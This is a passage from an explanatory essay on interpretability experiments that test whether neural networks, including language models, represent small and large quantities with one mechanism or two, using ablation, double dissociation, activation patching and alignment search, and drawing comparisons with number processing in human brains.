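| 4 and 8 | 8% | 31% | 64% | 64% | 31% | 8% |
| 8 and 16 | 0.7% | 6% | 30% | 64% | 68% | 42% |
| 16 and 32 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 30% | 68% | 92% |

The damage forms a band that moves with the window. The first and last rows alone look like a double dissociation, but the rows between them show no break in the damage.

Now suppose the network has two mechanisms with three units each. The first three units contribute equally to every quantity up to 4 and nothing to larger ones, and the other three do the opposite. Ablating the first and second units, or the second and third, removes two thirds of the response to 1, 2 and 4. Ablating the third and fourth, which belong to different mechanisms, removes a third of the response to every quantity. Ablating the fourth and fifth removes two thirds of the response to 8, 16 and 32. The affected quantities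 form two blocks, and the border between them stays between 4 and 8 whichever pair is ablated, which favours two mechanisms.

A network could also have two mechanisms that each contain value-tuned units. The damage would then move with the window within each range, but not across the border between them. To detect this, the experimenter can ablate one unit at a time and compare the effects on the quantities just below and just above the unit's preferred quantity. In the single code, the unit that prefers 4 supplies 26% of the response to 2 and 24% of the response to 8. If there were a border between 4 and 8, this unit would still contribute to the response to 2 but not to 8, and the unit that prefers 8 would contribute to the response to 16 but not to 4.

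Accuracy is a poor score for this test because it hides gradual losses. When the answer is read from the most active unit, ablating a pair of units causes errors on exactly the two numbers they prefer, so every row of the table would seem to show a sharp border. The drop in the margin between the right answer and its nearest competitor shows the gradual losses better. An experimenter who has to use accuracy should check whether the borders move when the window of ablated units does.

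The window should contain the same number of units at each step, because a network may have far more units for common small numbers than for large ones. If the window instead spanned a fixed number of doublings, the ablation would remove more units at the small end, and small quantities might seem unusually fragile.

A single mechanism could also produce a fixed border. If the training data contained only 1 to 4 and 20 to 80 items, the network might have few units that prefer 10, and the damage would stop at that gap even if the network read both groups of units by the same rule. Conversely, if one mechanism gradually gave way to another, the band could be fairly smooth. The sliding window can make one of these explanations much more probable, but the experimenter also needs to know which quantities were in the training data.

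### A counter that advances through the layers

A single mechanism does not always produce a double dissociation. Consider a network that counts by adding one item per layer. Layer 1 takes the count from 0 to 1, layer 2 takes it from 1 to 2, and so on until the items run out. If layer n acts only when it receives a count of n − 1, ablating layer 20 stops the count at 19. The network still counts sets of 1 to 19 items correctly but answers "19" for any larger set. Ablating layer 3 stops the count at 2, so the network miscounts sets of 3 or 4 items as well as sets of 30 or 40.

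Late damage therefore hurts only large counts, while early damage hurts large counts and some small ones. No layer matters only for small counts, because every large count passes through them on the way. As the experimenter slides the ablation through the layers, the lower edge of the damage moves up, but there is never an upper edge. (Patching activations between layers is a more direct test for a counter of this kind.)

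If an ablation impairs only large counts, that is weak evidence for a counter that reaches large numbers by way of small ones, since general damage often has the same effect. But if an ablation ruins 3 and spares 30, the network can't be reaching 30 by way of 3. Chater makes this point about brain damage, arguing that double dissociation is not a general method for uncovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model can't reproduce it.

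### The dispute over double dissociations

Neuropsychologists debated the same question when studying patients with brain damage. They traditionally took a double dissociation between two abilities as the best evidence that the brain has a separate module for each. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice described the exception that the tuned units illustrate. If neighbouring parts of a system handle neighbouring values along a continuum of processing space, damage at opposite ends produces opposite deficits even though the system isn't divided into modules.

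A second exception comes from *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, in which Plaut (1995) damaged different pathways in a word-reading network that connected spelling, meaning and sound. Damage to a pathway from spelling mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Damage to a pathway that helped the network settle on a meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. The network used both pathways for both kinds of word, so neither pathway was a module for one kind. Random damage to either pathway could also produce either deficit.

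Neuropsychologists often argued from one patient with each deficit, but Plaut's network could have produced such a pair even if both lesions had been in the same pathway. An experimenter with a language model can avoid relying on a single pair by ablating many random subsets of S and of L and reporting the whole distribution of results. If some subsets of S mainly impair large quantities, reporting only the best-looking subset would be misleading.

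Other double dissociations have been reinterpreted in a similar way. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, researchers have used the one between regular and irregular past tenses to argue that the brain has separate mechanisms for rules and words, but network models offer an alternative in which a single integrated system processes both kinds of past tense.

Defenders of double dissociation reply that a fully distributed network, in which every unit contributes to everything, does not produce a genuine one. Small networks can appear to, because a few units may have a large effect by chance. This reply seems right. The pathways in Plaut's network served different functions, and the units in the worked example respond most strongly to different numbers. So a reliable double dissociation is good evidence that the parts are specialised in some way, but weaker evidence that their specialisation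 matches the division the experimenter proposed.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, criticise the inference from dissociations to separate processes. A single process can mimic either kind of dissociation, and the inference assumes that a factor can affect one process while leaving others alone, an assumption they say most psychologists would reject. They propose looking instead for a reversed association, defined as any non-monotonic relation between performance on two tasks. If performance on the two tasks rises together under some conditions but moves in opposite directions under others, no single underlying quantity can drive both.

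The invented network from the section on ablation meets this standard. Its accuracy on the small range is lowest with S ablated, higher with L ablated, and highest when the network is intact. Its accuracy on the large range is lower with L ablated than in either of the other two conditions. If the ablations had only added different amounts of noise to one estimator, the two scores would have risen and fallen together across the three conditions.

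Dunn and Kirsner discussed the problem again in a 2003 editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* In the same issue, Kadlec and van Rooij accepted reversed association as sufficient evidence for at least two processes. Henson, commenting on Sternberg's work on modules, also treats a non-monotonic relation between two measures as strong evidence for more than one module. He assumes only that each measure always rises, or always falls, with what it measures.

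But the six tuned units produce a reversed association too. Without the first two units, the network keeps 32% of its response to 2 and 99.5% of its response to 16. Without the last two, it keeps 99.5% and 32%. The intact network has 100% of both, so across these three cases the response to 16 falls and then rises as the response to 2 increases. "At least two processes" is true here in the sense that an experimenter can damage each of the six units separately. A reversed association can thus rule out a single estimator in which only the noise varies. It can't distinguish value-tuned units from two mechanisms with a border, so the sliding window is still necessary.

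### Overlapping heads in language models

Language models contain sets of components that divide a range of quantities among themselves in this way. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". To do this, the model has to track how many words remain.

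They first patched activations from a prompt with a shorter target length into a prompt with a longer one. Patching at the token after the number made the model end the sentence early, but only up to layer 18. Later layers no longer used the information at that token. In layer 18, only three attention heads carried a noticeable amount of that information to the words of the sentence. One responded most strongly fairly early in the sentence, another began to respond strongly in the middle, and the third was strongest at the end. Their responses overlapped, and the combined response rose smoothly until just before the target length.

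All three heads read the target length from the same stored vectors, and they seem to make the same kind of comparison between it and the current position. Even so, ablating only the first head would presumably impair the model's ability to detect a distant ending, and ablating only the last would impair its ability to detect a near one. These results would look like evidence of separate mechanisms for large and small distances. Dunefsky and colleagues did not ablate the heads one at a time.

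The published curves plot responses against the fraction of the sentence completed, so they are not quite tuning curves for number. The midpoint of a 4-word sentence, with 2 words left, falls at the same point on the plot as the midpoint of a 20-word sentence, with 10 left. Testing small distances against large ones would require sorting the responses by the number of words left.

For targets below 11 words, the model's sentences almost always had exactly the right length. Above that, errors grew slowly, and at 24 words the median error was still less than 4. The same three heads counted down in sentences of different lengths, so this error curve gives no reason to assume an exact mechanism for short sentences and an approximate one for long ones. A separate mechanism for short sentences could still exist, since the experiment looked for components that track length, not for extra ones that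 only short sentences need.

In a second task, the model read strings of random characters, all of the same length, and had to predict where the next string would end. Dunefsky and colleagues took activations from the ends of strings of 10 to 24 characters and copied them into prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50. The model then usually ended the next string at about the shorter length. It seems to store short and long lengths in a form that the same later components can use.

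*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much text has a fixed line width, so a model that predicts it must detect when the next word will no longer fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features, which are directions in activation space identified by a separately trained dictionary. Ten features responded to the number of characters since the last line break. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and the features for higher counts covered wider ranges, like the tuned units in the worked example.

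The average activations for all 150 counts lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations in those six dimensions with the averages for another count, the model's prediction of whether to break the line changed. Setting such a subspace to zero hurt the prediction of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. So the ten features look like parts of one representation, although separately ablating the features at opposite ends of the range would probably produce a double dissociation.

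Gurnee and colleagues also explain why a network might divide the work like this. If the network represented 150 counts on a straight line, it would need either enormous activations for the highest counts or tiny gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve through several dimensions avoids both problems, but the output of a single attention head has too little curvature to produce it, so several heads must each contribute a piece. If this reasoning applies to other quantities, overlapping components should be common, and value-tuned units are a more serious alternative than a toy example might suggest.

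The heads that compare the current count with the line width complicate the sliding-window test. Each of three heads in one layer responds most at a different distance from the end of the line. The output of the first varies a lot from 0 to 10 characters remaining and again from 15 to 20, but less in between. On its own, it would hardly distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17. The second head's output varies most from 10 to 20, and the third's from 5 to 15, so together the three distinguish all the distances. Ablating the first head could therefore damage two separate ranges instead of one, so an isolated patch of damage far from a unit's preferred number does not prove that there is another mechanism.

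These experiments removed or changed whole subspaces and did not compare the damage to low and high counts. The ten features would be a good place to try the sliding window, because their preferred ranges are already known. The features' directions aren't independent, so removing one also removes part of its neighbours, and the experimenter would have to allow for this.

### One operation learned twice

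A double dissociation can also be real when the two mechanisms perform the same operation. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to add each of two pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. Since the operation was the same, a network could have used the same weights for both pairs.

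To find the weights that each pair needed, Csordás and colleagues froze the trained network and learned a mask that kept or removed each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. They then removed the weights that one pair's mask had kept and tested both pairs.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Those for the first pair | 2% | 100% |
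| Recurrent (LSTM) | Those for the second pair | 99% | 2% |
| Feedforward | Those for the first pair | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for the second pair | 92% | 21% |

The recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, uses the same method to add two different pairs of numbers. Yet it shows an almost perfect double dissociation between the two additions, so they count as distinct mechanisms by the criterion of separate modifiability.

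In a related experiment, the network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication. The two operations then shared more weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are. These were small networks from 2020. A large language model may duplicate less because it sends nearly everything through the same residual stream.

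A network may process 3 and 30 with different components even if it uses the same mechanism for both. If the training images showed small sets as photographs of animals and large sets as patterns of dots, the network might learn two copies of the same estimation procedure, one for each kind of image. Ablating either copy would then impair only one range of quantities. Testing the network on small and large sets of both animals and dots would help reveal this. If ablating some components impairs estimates of dots at every quantity but doesn't affect estimates of animals, the components are specialized by kind of image rather than by quantity.

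### Number in the human brain

Findings from human brains can also be read as evidence for one code or two. Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges*, scanned eight people while they looked at sets of 1 to 7 items and, separately, 1 to 64. In six areas, the preferred number (the one that produced the strongest response) changed gradually across the surface of the brain. Sites with preferred numbers above 7 lay at the far end of the same maps, next to the sites with the highest preferred numbers in the small range.

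The preferred numbers hardly depended on the range shown. The average number shown rose by 454% from one range to the other, but the median change in preferred number was only about 3.6%. Less of the brain's surface was devoted to larger numbers, and the tuning for them was broader. Cai and colleagues propose a single mechanism for numbers up to 64, and suggest that these differences explain why people name the size of small sets more accurately.

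However, a scanner can easily blur the border between two groups of neurons. Each recording site contains about 250,000 neurons, and a site that responded most to 2 items had a tuning curve about 10 items wide. If small and large numbers had different kinds of neurons that lay next to each other, the map could still look continuous.

*Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers in the human medial temporal lobe* (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2023) recorded single neurons in 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The participants saw 0 to 9 dots for half a second and judged whether the number was even or odd. Their errors and reaction times began to increase at about 4. Of 801 neurons, 121 responded selectively to number, and their overlapping tuning curves covered the whole range.

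Within this continuum, Kutter and colleagues found a change at about the same place. Neurons that preferred 0 to 3 had narrow tuning curves of roughly constant width, and their activity fell below its resting level in response to other numbers. Neurons that preferred 4 or more did not show this suppression, and their tuning widened with the preferred number from about 4 or 5 upward. An algorithm that grouped the combined activity without being given the numbers put 0 to 4 in one cluster and 5 to 9 in another. The border was between 3 and 4 in one analysis and between 4 and 5 in two others, so its exact position is uncertain.

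Kutter and colleagues conclude that there are two mechanisms. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Brain Perceives Small Numbers Better* (2023) explains that one would estimate quantities of any size and the other would sharpen the estimate for small ones. This reading reconciles much of the evidence. The maps seen in the scanner could reflect the estimator, while the suppression makes its response to small numbers more precise. But the studies recorded from different parts of the brain, and Kutter and colleagues say they don't know whether their finding holds elsewhere. They also tested no numbers above 9.

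If a network were built this way, the sliding window might miss the second mechanism. Ablating the tuned units would damage a band of numbers that moved smoothly from small to large, perhaps narrower below 4. The sharpening might come from other units that suppress the tuned ones and have no strong preference for any number. Kutter and colleagues suspect that broadly tuned inhibitory neurons do this in the brain. An experimenter should therefore also ablate components that affect small answers without being tuned to small numbers. If this widens the tuning curves for 1 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the network has a separate mechanism for making small numbers exact.

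Several early visual mechanisms may also lead into a common later stage, as Fornaciai and Park (2017) infer from the timing of brain responses in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*. They measured electrical activity on the scalp of 33 people who watched displays of 1, 2 or 4 dots and displays of 100, 200 or 400. About 100 milliseconds after a display appeared, the brain's response to number differed markedly between the two ranges. By 160 to 180 milliseconds, both ranges produced a strong response to number over the same region.

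That would be a case of two mechanisms with a shared part. But the smallest dots in the large displays had less than a thirtieth of the area of the smallest dots in the small displays, so the early difference may partly reflect how the brain handles tiny, tightly packed dots. Izard and colleagues saw no such difference in infants, but they found a double dissociation between changes of number and changes of object. With only 12 infants in each group, they could have missed a modest difference between small and large numbers.

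All of these studies observed activity in intact brains. Brain damage is closer to an ablation, and in 1994 Dehaene and Cohen described patients who could still say how many items were in very small sets but could no longer count larger ones. General damage would also produce a single dissociation in this direction. Counting items one by one also differs from estimating at a glance, so the patients may have struggled with larger sets because they lost track of which items they had counted.

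## Exchanging activations between small and large quantities

Ablation shows that a network needs a component but not what the component contributes. If ablating an attention head makes the network answer incorrectly for 30 items, the head may carry the number of items, or it may only help the network track its position in a long list. Activation patching can distinguish these cases, because copying the head's activation from a run on 30 items into a run on 3 should change the answer to "30" only if the head carries the number.

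The donor and recipient should differ only in quantity. If both are mixed lists of 50 letters, one with 3 targets and the other with 30, every token in one has a counterpart in the other. It is best to record the probability of every number, because a patch may make the donor's number much more likely without making it the most likely. The experimenter should also patch with the donor and recipient swapped.

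Each hypothesis needs a predicted answer before the experiment, because almost any change is easy to explain afterwards. If both ranges use the component in the same way, the answer should change to the quantity the activation was copied from, whether the copy goes from small to large or from large to small. If only a small-range mechanism uses the component, copying its activation from a run on 3 into a run on 30 should leave the answer at 30. An answer of 17 or 100 fits neither hypothesis and suggests that the patch disrupted the network.

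Two controls help rule out such disruption. Copying the recipient's own activation back into it must not change anything. Copying from another list that also has 30 targets, but in different places, should leave the answer at 30. If it doesn't, the patch is transferring something besides the quantity.

### Learning on small quantities, testing on large ones

Copying a whole activation moves everything in it, including information about words and positions. A more demanding test isolates the part that represents quantity, using small sets only, and then tries to set large quantities with it. The simplest version needs only averages. If m(n) is the component's average activation for n items, then

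v = m(4) − m(3)

is the step from 3 to 4. The experimenter adds v to the activation in a run on 30 and sees how the answer changes. The reverse test adds the step from 30 to 40 to a run on 3.

| Step learned | Added to a run on | One evenly spaced number line | One logarithmic number line | Separate representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 30 | 31 | 40 | No orderly change |
| 30 to 40 | 3 | 13 | 4 | No orderly change |

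On a logarithmic number line, equal steps stand for equal ratios, so v, the step from 3 to 4, multiplies any number by 4/3 and should move 30 to 40. An experimenter who accepted only 31 as a success would wrongly reject a shared number line. Adding half of v, all of it and twice as much is a clearer test. The answers should be about 35, 40 and 53 if the line is logarithmic, and should barely move from 30 if it is evenly spaced.

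The absence of an orderly change is harder to interpret, because it can occur without two separate mechanisms. If units are tuned to particular values, the step from 3 to 4 mainly changes units that respond to small numbers and barely affects those that respond to numbers near 30. A single curved number line, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could also be responsible, because the direction from 3 to 4 may be quite different from the direction from 30 to 40. The experimenter can check by adding the same step to runs on 5, 6, 8, 12 and so on. The effect should fade gradually if the cause is tuning or a curve, but stop at the border if there are two mechanisms.

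### What success and failure mean

If the exchange works both ways, the two ranges share a representation at that point in the network, but they may still have separate mechanisms before or after it. Late layers are especially uninformative because their activations mostly represent the answer the network is about to give, so an exchange is more informative in the earliest layer where it works. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, patching the final layer at the last token before the answer made one model give the donor's count 95.8% of the time and another 100% of the time.

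An exact mechanism that works only up to a limit would make the exchange succeed in only one direction. Copying activations from 3 into 30 would make the network answer "3", while copying from 30 into 3 would produce at best a guess. But if an experimenter has learned a separate subspace from each range, the large-range subspace may fail just because the network's activations for large sets are noisier.

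Failure to transfer both from small to large quantities and from large to small is evidence of separate mechanisms only if the method works within each range. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, researchers fitted a direction that predicted the running count in texts containing ten records, then used it to steer answers about texts containing three. Steering did not reliably raise or lower the answer in any layer. They tested only ten texts per model, and a direction that predicts the count may not be one the model uses. If the direction also failed to steer answers about ten records, we could not use the result to judge whether small and large quantities have separate mechanisms.

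Differences in vector length are another ordinary cause of failure. Transformers rescale each vector before a component processes it, so adding the same step to a longer vector has less effect. The patched activation may also be unnatural. A run on 30 with one component from a run on 3 contains two conflicting quantities, a combination the network may never have encountered in training. One can avoid mixing small and large quantities by learning a subspace from runs on 1 to 4 and using it to exchange activations between runs on 20 and 30. Only the choice of subspace then depends on small numbers.

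### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search is used to look for a subspace, rather than the single direction that averaging gives for each step. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this method as activation patching in transformed coordinates.

The experimenter begins with a simple algorithm that might describe the network, such as "count the targets, then report the count". It has one variable, the count. The search then needs a reversible transformation that turns the component's activations into new coordinates, some for the count and the rest for everything else. For each pair of inputs, the experimenter replaces the recipient's count coordinates with the donor's, transforms the result back and lets the network finish. If the transformation is a rotation, this amounts to

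h_patched = h_recipient + P(h_donor − h_recipient)

where h is the activation vector and P keeps only the part that lies in the count subspace.

At first the transformation is arbitrary and the patch does nothing useful. The experimenter keeps the network fixed and adjusts the transformation by gradient descent to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, which is the donor's count. After training on many pairs, the experimenter measures how often the two answers agree on new pairs. This measure is called interchange intervention accuracy, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In the original method the experimenter also had to try different subspace sizes, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the size as well.

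A perfect score does not show what the subspace represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments for equality between two things and entailment between two words. But the representation of entailment consisted of parts that represented the identity of the words. Something similar could easily happen with small quantities, because four numbers give only twelve ordered pairs of different counts. A subspace could store four unrelated labels without representing the order of the numbers.

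It makes sense to train the subspace on 1, 2 and 4 and test it on 3 before trying 20 and 30. For the large range, the experimenter needs to compare it with a random subspace of the same size and a subspace trained on large quantities. Suppose the small-range subspace moves the answer from 20 to 30 in 85% of pairs, the large-range one does so in 90% and the random one in 2%. Then the network uses nearly the same representation for both ranges. If the small-range subspace also succeeded in only 2% of pairs, the representations would be different, though they could still be distant parts of one curve.

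### Patches that work for the wrong reason

A patch can change the answer exactly as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use the patched subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch may work by activating a dormant pathway. The risk of being misled is greatest when the experimenter has searched for a subspace that produces the desired answer.

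Suppose a component contains two numbers, x and y. The first equals the number of items, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but later layers would add twice its value to an estimate they receive from elsewhere. This component doesn't contribute to counting. Its state is (30, 0) for 30 items and (3, 0) for 3, and copying the whole state from one run to the other doesn't change the estimate because y is still 0.

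Suppose the experimenter patches only the diagonal direction, in which x and y change by equal amounts. The donor's x is 27 lower than the recipient's, and their y values are equal, so the patch subtracts 13.5 from both coordinates and produces (16.5, −13.5). Later layers add twice −13.5 to their estimate of 30, and the network answers "3", the donor's count. The same calculation gives the donor's count for every pair of numbers. A subspace learned on 1 to 4 would therefore get a perfect score when tested on 20 to 80, even though the network never uses that subspace to count.

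Makelov and colleagues found a comparable case in a language model that had to name the recipient of a gift. Patching one direction in an MLP layer changed the model's predictions considerably, but patching the whole layer did not.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. A test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues observed these cases because of how they trained and evaluated their subspaces. The objection to the definition seems reasonable, because when a quantity involves many neurons, the best direction for it will often include some activity that later layers ignore, and this alone doesn't make the explanation wrong.

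The two sides have since moved closer. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the study by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The abstract of that version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, now attributes the illusions to naive ways of intervening on subspaces. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Position* that a successful intervention shows that changing an activation changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that the experimenter has found the mechanism behind the behaviour.

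Two checks would catch the invented component above: patching the whole component as well as the subspace, and measuring whether the part that later layers read varies with quantity in ordinary runs. These checks matter most for exchanges between small and large quantities. Going from 4 to 3 changes y by 0.5, while going from 30 to 3 changes it by 13.5, so a dormant pathway has far more influence in the second case.

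### A transplanted count that continues

The most detailed experiments on exchanging counts come from Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They used lists of one to nine fruits and images of one to nine shapes, and report most results for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Because the logit lens gave noisy results for numbers, they developed CountScope, a method that uses a short prompt with a placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. The experimenter copies the activations of, say, the fifth apple in a list into the placeholder, and the model's answer shows what count those activations carry.

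In lists that repeated one fruit, the activations of each item carried its position. The model gave the right position a probability of 0.94 to 1.00 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the last two. In lists of different fruits, the probability was 1.00 for the first three items, 0.69 for the fourth, 0.57 for the fifth and 0.26 for the sixth. The commas in the same lists carried the count with a probability of at least 0.90 throughout, usually one ahead, so the third comma carried 4. The decline across items therefore reflected where the model stored the count, although it resembles the limit of an exact mechanism for three or four items. An exchange of activations should include the separators as well as the items.

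The method also works outside lists, at least with small numbers. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that in running text, the correct position received an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.02 for other numbers. In photographs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.15.

To score an exchange, Hasani and colleagues use a measure called causal influence:

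CI = ½ [(P_after(a) − P_before(a)) + (P_before(b) − P_after(b))]

where a is the answer that the hypothesis predicts, b is the recipient's original answer, and P is the probability the model gives it before or after the patch. A perfect exchange scores 1. A patch that only destroys the original answer can score 0.5, so it is safer to report the two halves separately.

Zeroing the list in the text model lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.98 for four items and 0.68 for three, but by only 0.07 for two and not at all for one. The model probably answers "1" or "2" when the list is unavailable, as in the earlier example of a damaged network that always answers "3", so the result doesn't show that it lost only the larger counts. Exchanging lists is more informative. The answer tended to follow the donor's count, with a causal influence of 0.61, while exchanging the questions had almost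 no effect (0.02).

In the continued-counting experiment, Hasani and colleagues copied the activations for the last k items of a donor list into the first k positions of a recipient list. With 5 apples in the donor, 4 in the recipient and k = 2, the recipient's first two positions then carry the counts 4 and 5. If the model counts on from there, it counts the remaining two apples as 6 and 7 and answers 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. A model that computes the total from the number of items should still answer 4.

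When the question came before the list, the text model's causal influence was 0.23 for k = 1, 0.90 for k = 2 and 0.71 for k = 3. The result for k = 2 is strong because the predicted answer received an average probability of 0.82. For k = 1, the predicted answer received almost no probability, and the whole score came from the original answer becoming less likely. When the question came after the list, no score exceeded 0.16, so the text model may count differently when it processes the list before the instruction to count. The vision-language model scored between 0.22 and 0.51.

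These results favour a single procedure that updates a count from item to item. If the first few items had a separate mechanism, it is hard to see how the second position could take over a count of 5 and pass it on. But all the scores are averages, which could hide a border between 4 and 5. Separately scoring the exchanges that cross from 4 to 5 would test for one. No list had more than nine items, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model handles 20 to 80 in the same way.

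Another of their experiments shows why an exchange might work in only one direction. When they swapped only the last item of two lists, the answer tended towards the donor's count if the donor was longer, and towards one less than the recipient's count if the donor was shorter. They infer that the model outputs the largest count encoded anywhere in the list. If so, copying the last item of a long list into a short one raises the answer a lot, while the reverse lowers it by one. An experimenter might mistake this asymmetry for evidence of two mechanisms.

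They also came close to testing whether something learned on one range works on another. They took the difference between the average activations at two positions, such as 3 and 6, and added it to an item at position 3 to make it act like the sixth. In the text model, causal influence was 0.60 to 0.85 for shifts of one to four positions, and vectors learned from fruits also worked on animals. However, they added each vector at the same position it was computed from. Adding the vector for the step from 1 to 2 to the seventh item would show whether small and larger counts share a direction.

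### Small counts become readable in earlier layers

Hasani and colleagues found that small counts became distinguishable in early layers and larger ones only in later layers. With CountScope, the counts from 1 to 9 appeared one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28. Both this and the continued-counting result fit a counter that advances through the layers. An attention head can only read what earlier layers have computed, so if each item's count depends on the finished count of the item before it, every additional item needs at least one more layer.

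A single estimate that sharpens gradually could produce the same order. Hasani and colleagues found that the activations for higher counts were closer together, so these counts would take longer to separate even if the model began working on all of them at once. Halfway through processing a list of nine items, a serial counter should represent a smaller number, such as 5, while a gradually sharpening estimate should already be near 9, so checking the activations at that point would help distinguish the two.

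They conclude that the number of layers limits how far a model can count, and they tested this further in a second study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026). They used vertical bars to divide long lists into parts of six to nine items, and the model wrote down the count for each part and added the counts. For lists of 21 to 30 items, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13% to 61%. Accuracy stayed at 13% when the list was divided but the model didn't write down the partial counts, and it was 11% when the model was asked for steps but the list wasn't divided.

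The number of layers can't be the only limit, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has as many layers as Qwen2.5-7B but more training in mathematics. When the lists weren't divided, it got 95% of those with 11 to 20 items right, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. It got 54% of lists with 21 to 30 items right.

CountScope showed that the count started again after each bar. To find out how the model combined the partial counts, Hasani and colleagues exchanged activations between two answers in progress. In their example, one answer had partial counts of 7, 4 and 8, and the other had 5, 6 and 3. Exchanging the activations for the middle part in layers 18 to 24 changed the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12. The model therefore added the transplanted 6 to the other partial counts.

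A model that works this way uses an extra mechanism for large quantities, because it adds partial counts for 30 items but not for 3. One attention head in layer 22 mattered most for the partial counts, and a different head in the same layer mattered most for the total. Ablating the second head would presumably harm answers about long lists but not about lists with a single part. But this division comes from the instructions and the bars, so we can infer little from it about how the same model counts 30 items without writing anything down.

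### Necessary and readable, but not transferable

A component can pass several weaker tests and still fail an exchange test. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He tested whether ablating a selected head damages the task, whether a probe can decode the task from the head's activation, whether restoring that activation in the same prompt repairs the damage, and whether copying it into another prompt makes the model carry out the donor prompt's computation.

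One head in Qwen2.5-7B did well on the first three. It belonged to a set of five heads whose ablation harmed clock-time problems far more than other tasks, and restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's activation from a problem about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.21, but a control patch from a prompt with the same computation raised it by 1.34. The control showed that the patch had moved something general about the prompt rather than the choice of addition.

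None of the heads he tested transferred a computation cleanly. However, he tested only attention heads, and he ran the full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The failures also don't prove that the models have no transferable state. In one check, a direction known to represent a task raised accuracy from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In another, he trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract. In one of the three resulting models, an intervention raised the rate of switching operations from 4% to 94%. The other two had not formed a strong state of the kind he was trying to move.

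Copying activations seems to transfer counts more easily than operations. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* had models list records from a long text without numbering them, then copied the activations of item 4, 6 or 8 into the position before it. One model next listed the record after the copied item in 24 of 30 trials, and another did so in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 in controls that copied the target's own activations. The copied activations also contained information about the record itself, so the models may have continued from that record instead of from a number.

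Quirke's result matters most for a network that switches between two procedures, such as exact counting for 3 and estimation for 30. The experimenter would then need to transplant the choice of procedure as well as the quantity, for instance to make the network estimate a set of 3. If that failed, the network might have no such choice to transplant, or the experimenter might have picked the wrong component.

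## Telling a split by size from a split by precision

One rival explanation is that a network processes every number twice, once roughly and once exactly. Suppose an ablation damages the exact part, so that the network misses by two, answering 49 instead of 47 and 5 instead of 3. The damage is the same in both cases, but many experimenters would call the first answer nearly right and the second wrong, and might conclude that they had removed a mechanism for small quantities.

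The hypothetical result in the section on ablation left this possibility open, because the network there gave the sizes of large sets only in tens. The best evidence that language models divide numbers by precision comes from arithmetic with written numbers.

### One sum, two pathways

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's MLPs with features, as in the work on line breaks, and tracked which features activated which others.

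One pathway estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

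Neither pathway is enough alone, because the rough estimate of 92 is wrong and many numbers end in 5. Together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. The rough estimate can therefore be off by up to four and still lead to the exact answer.

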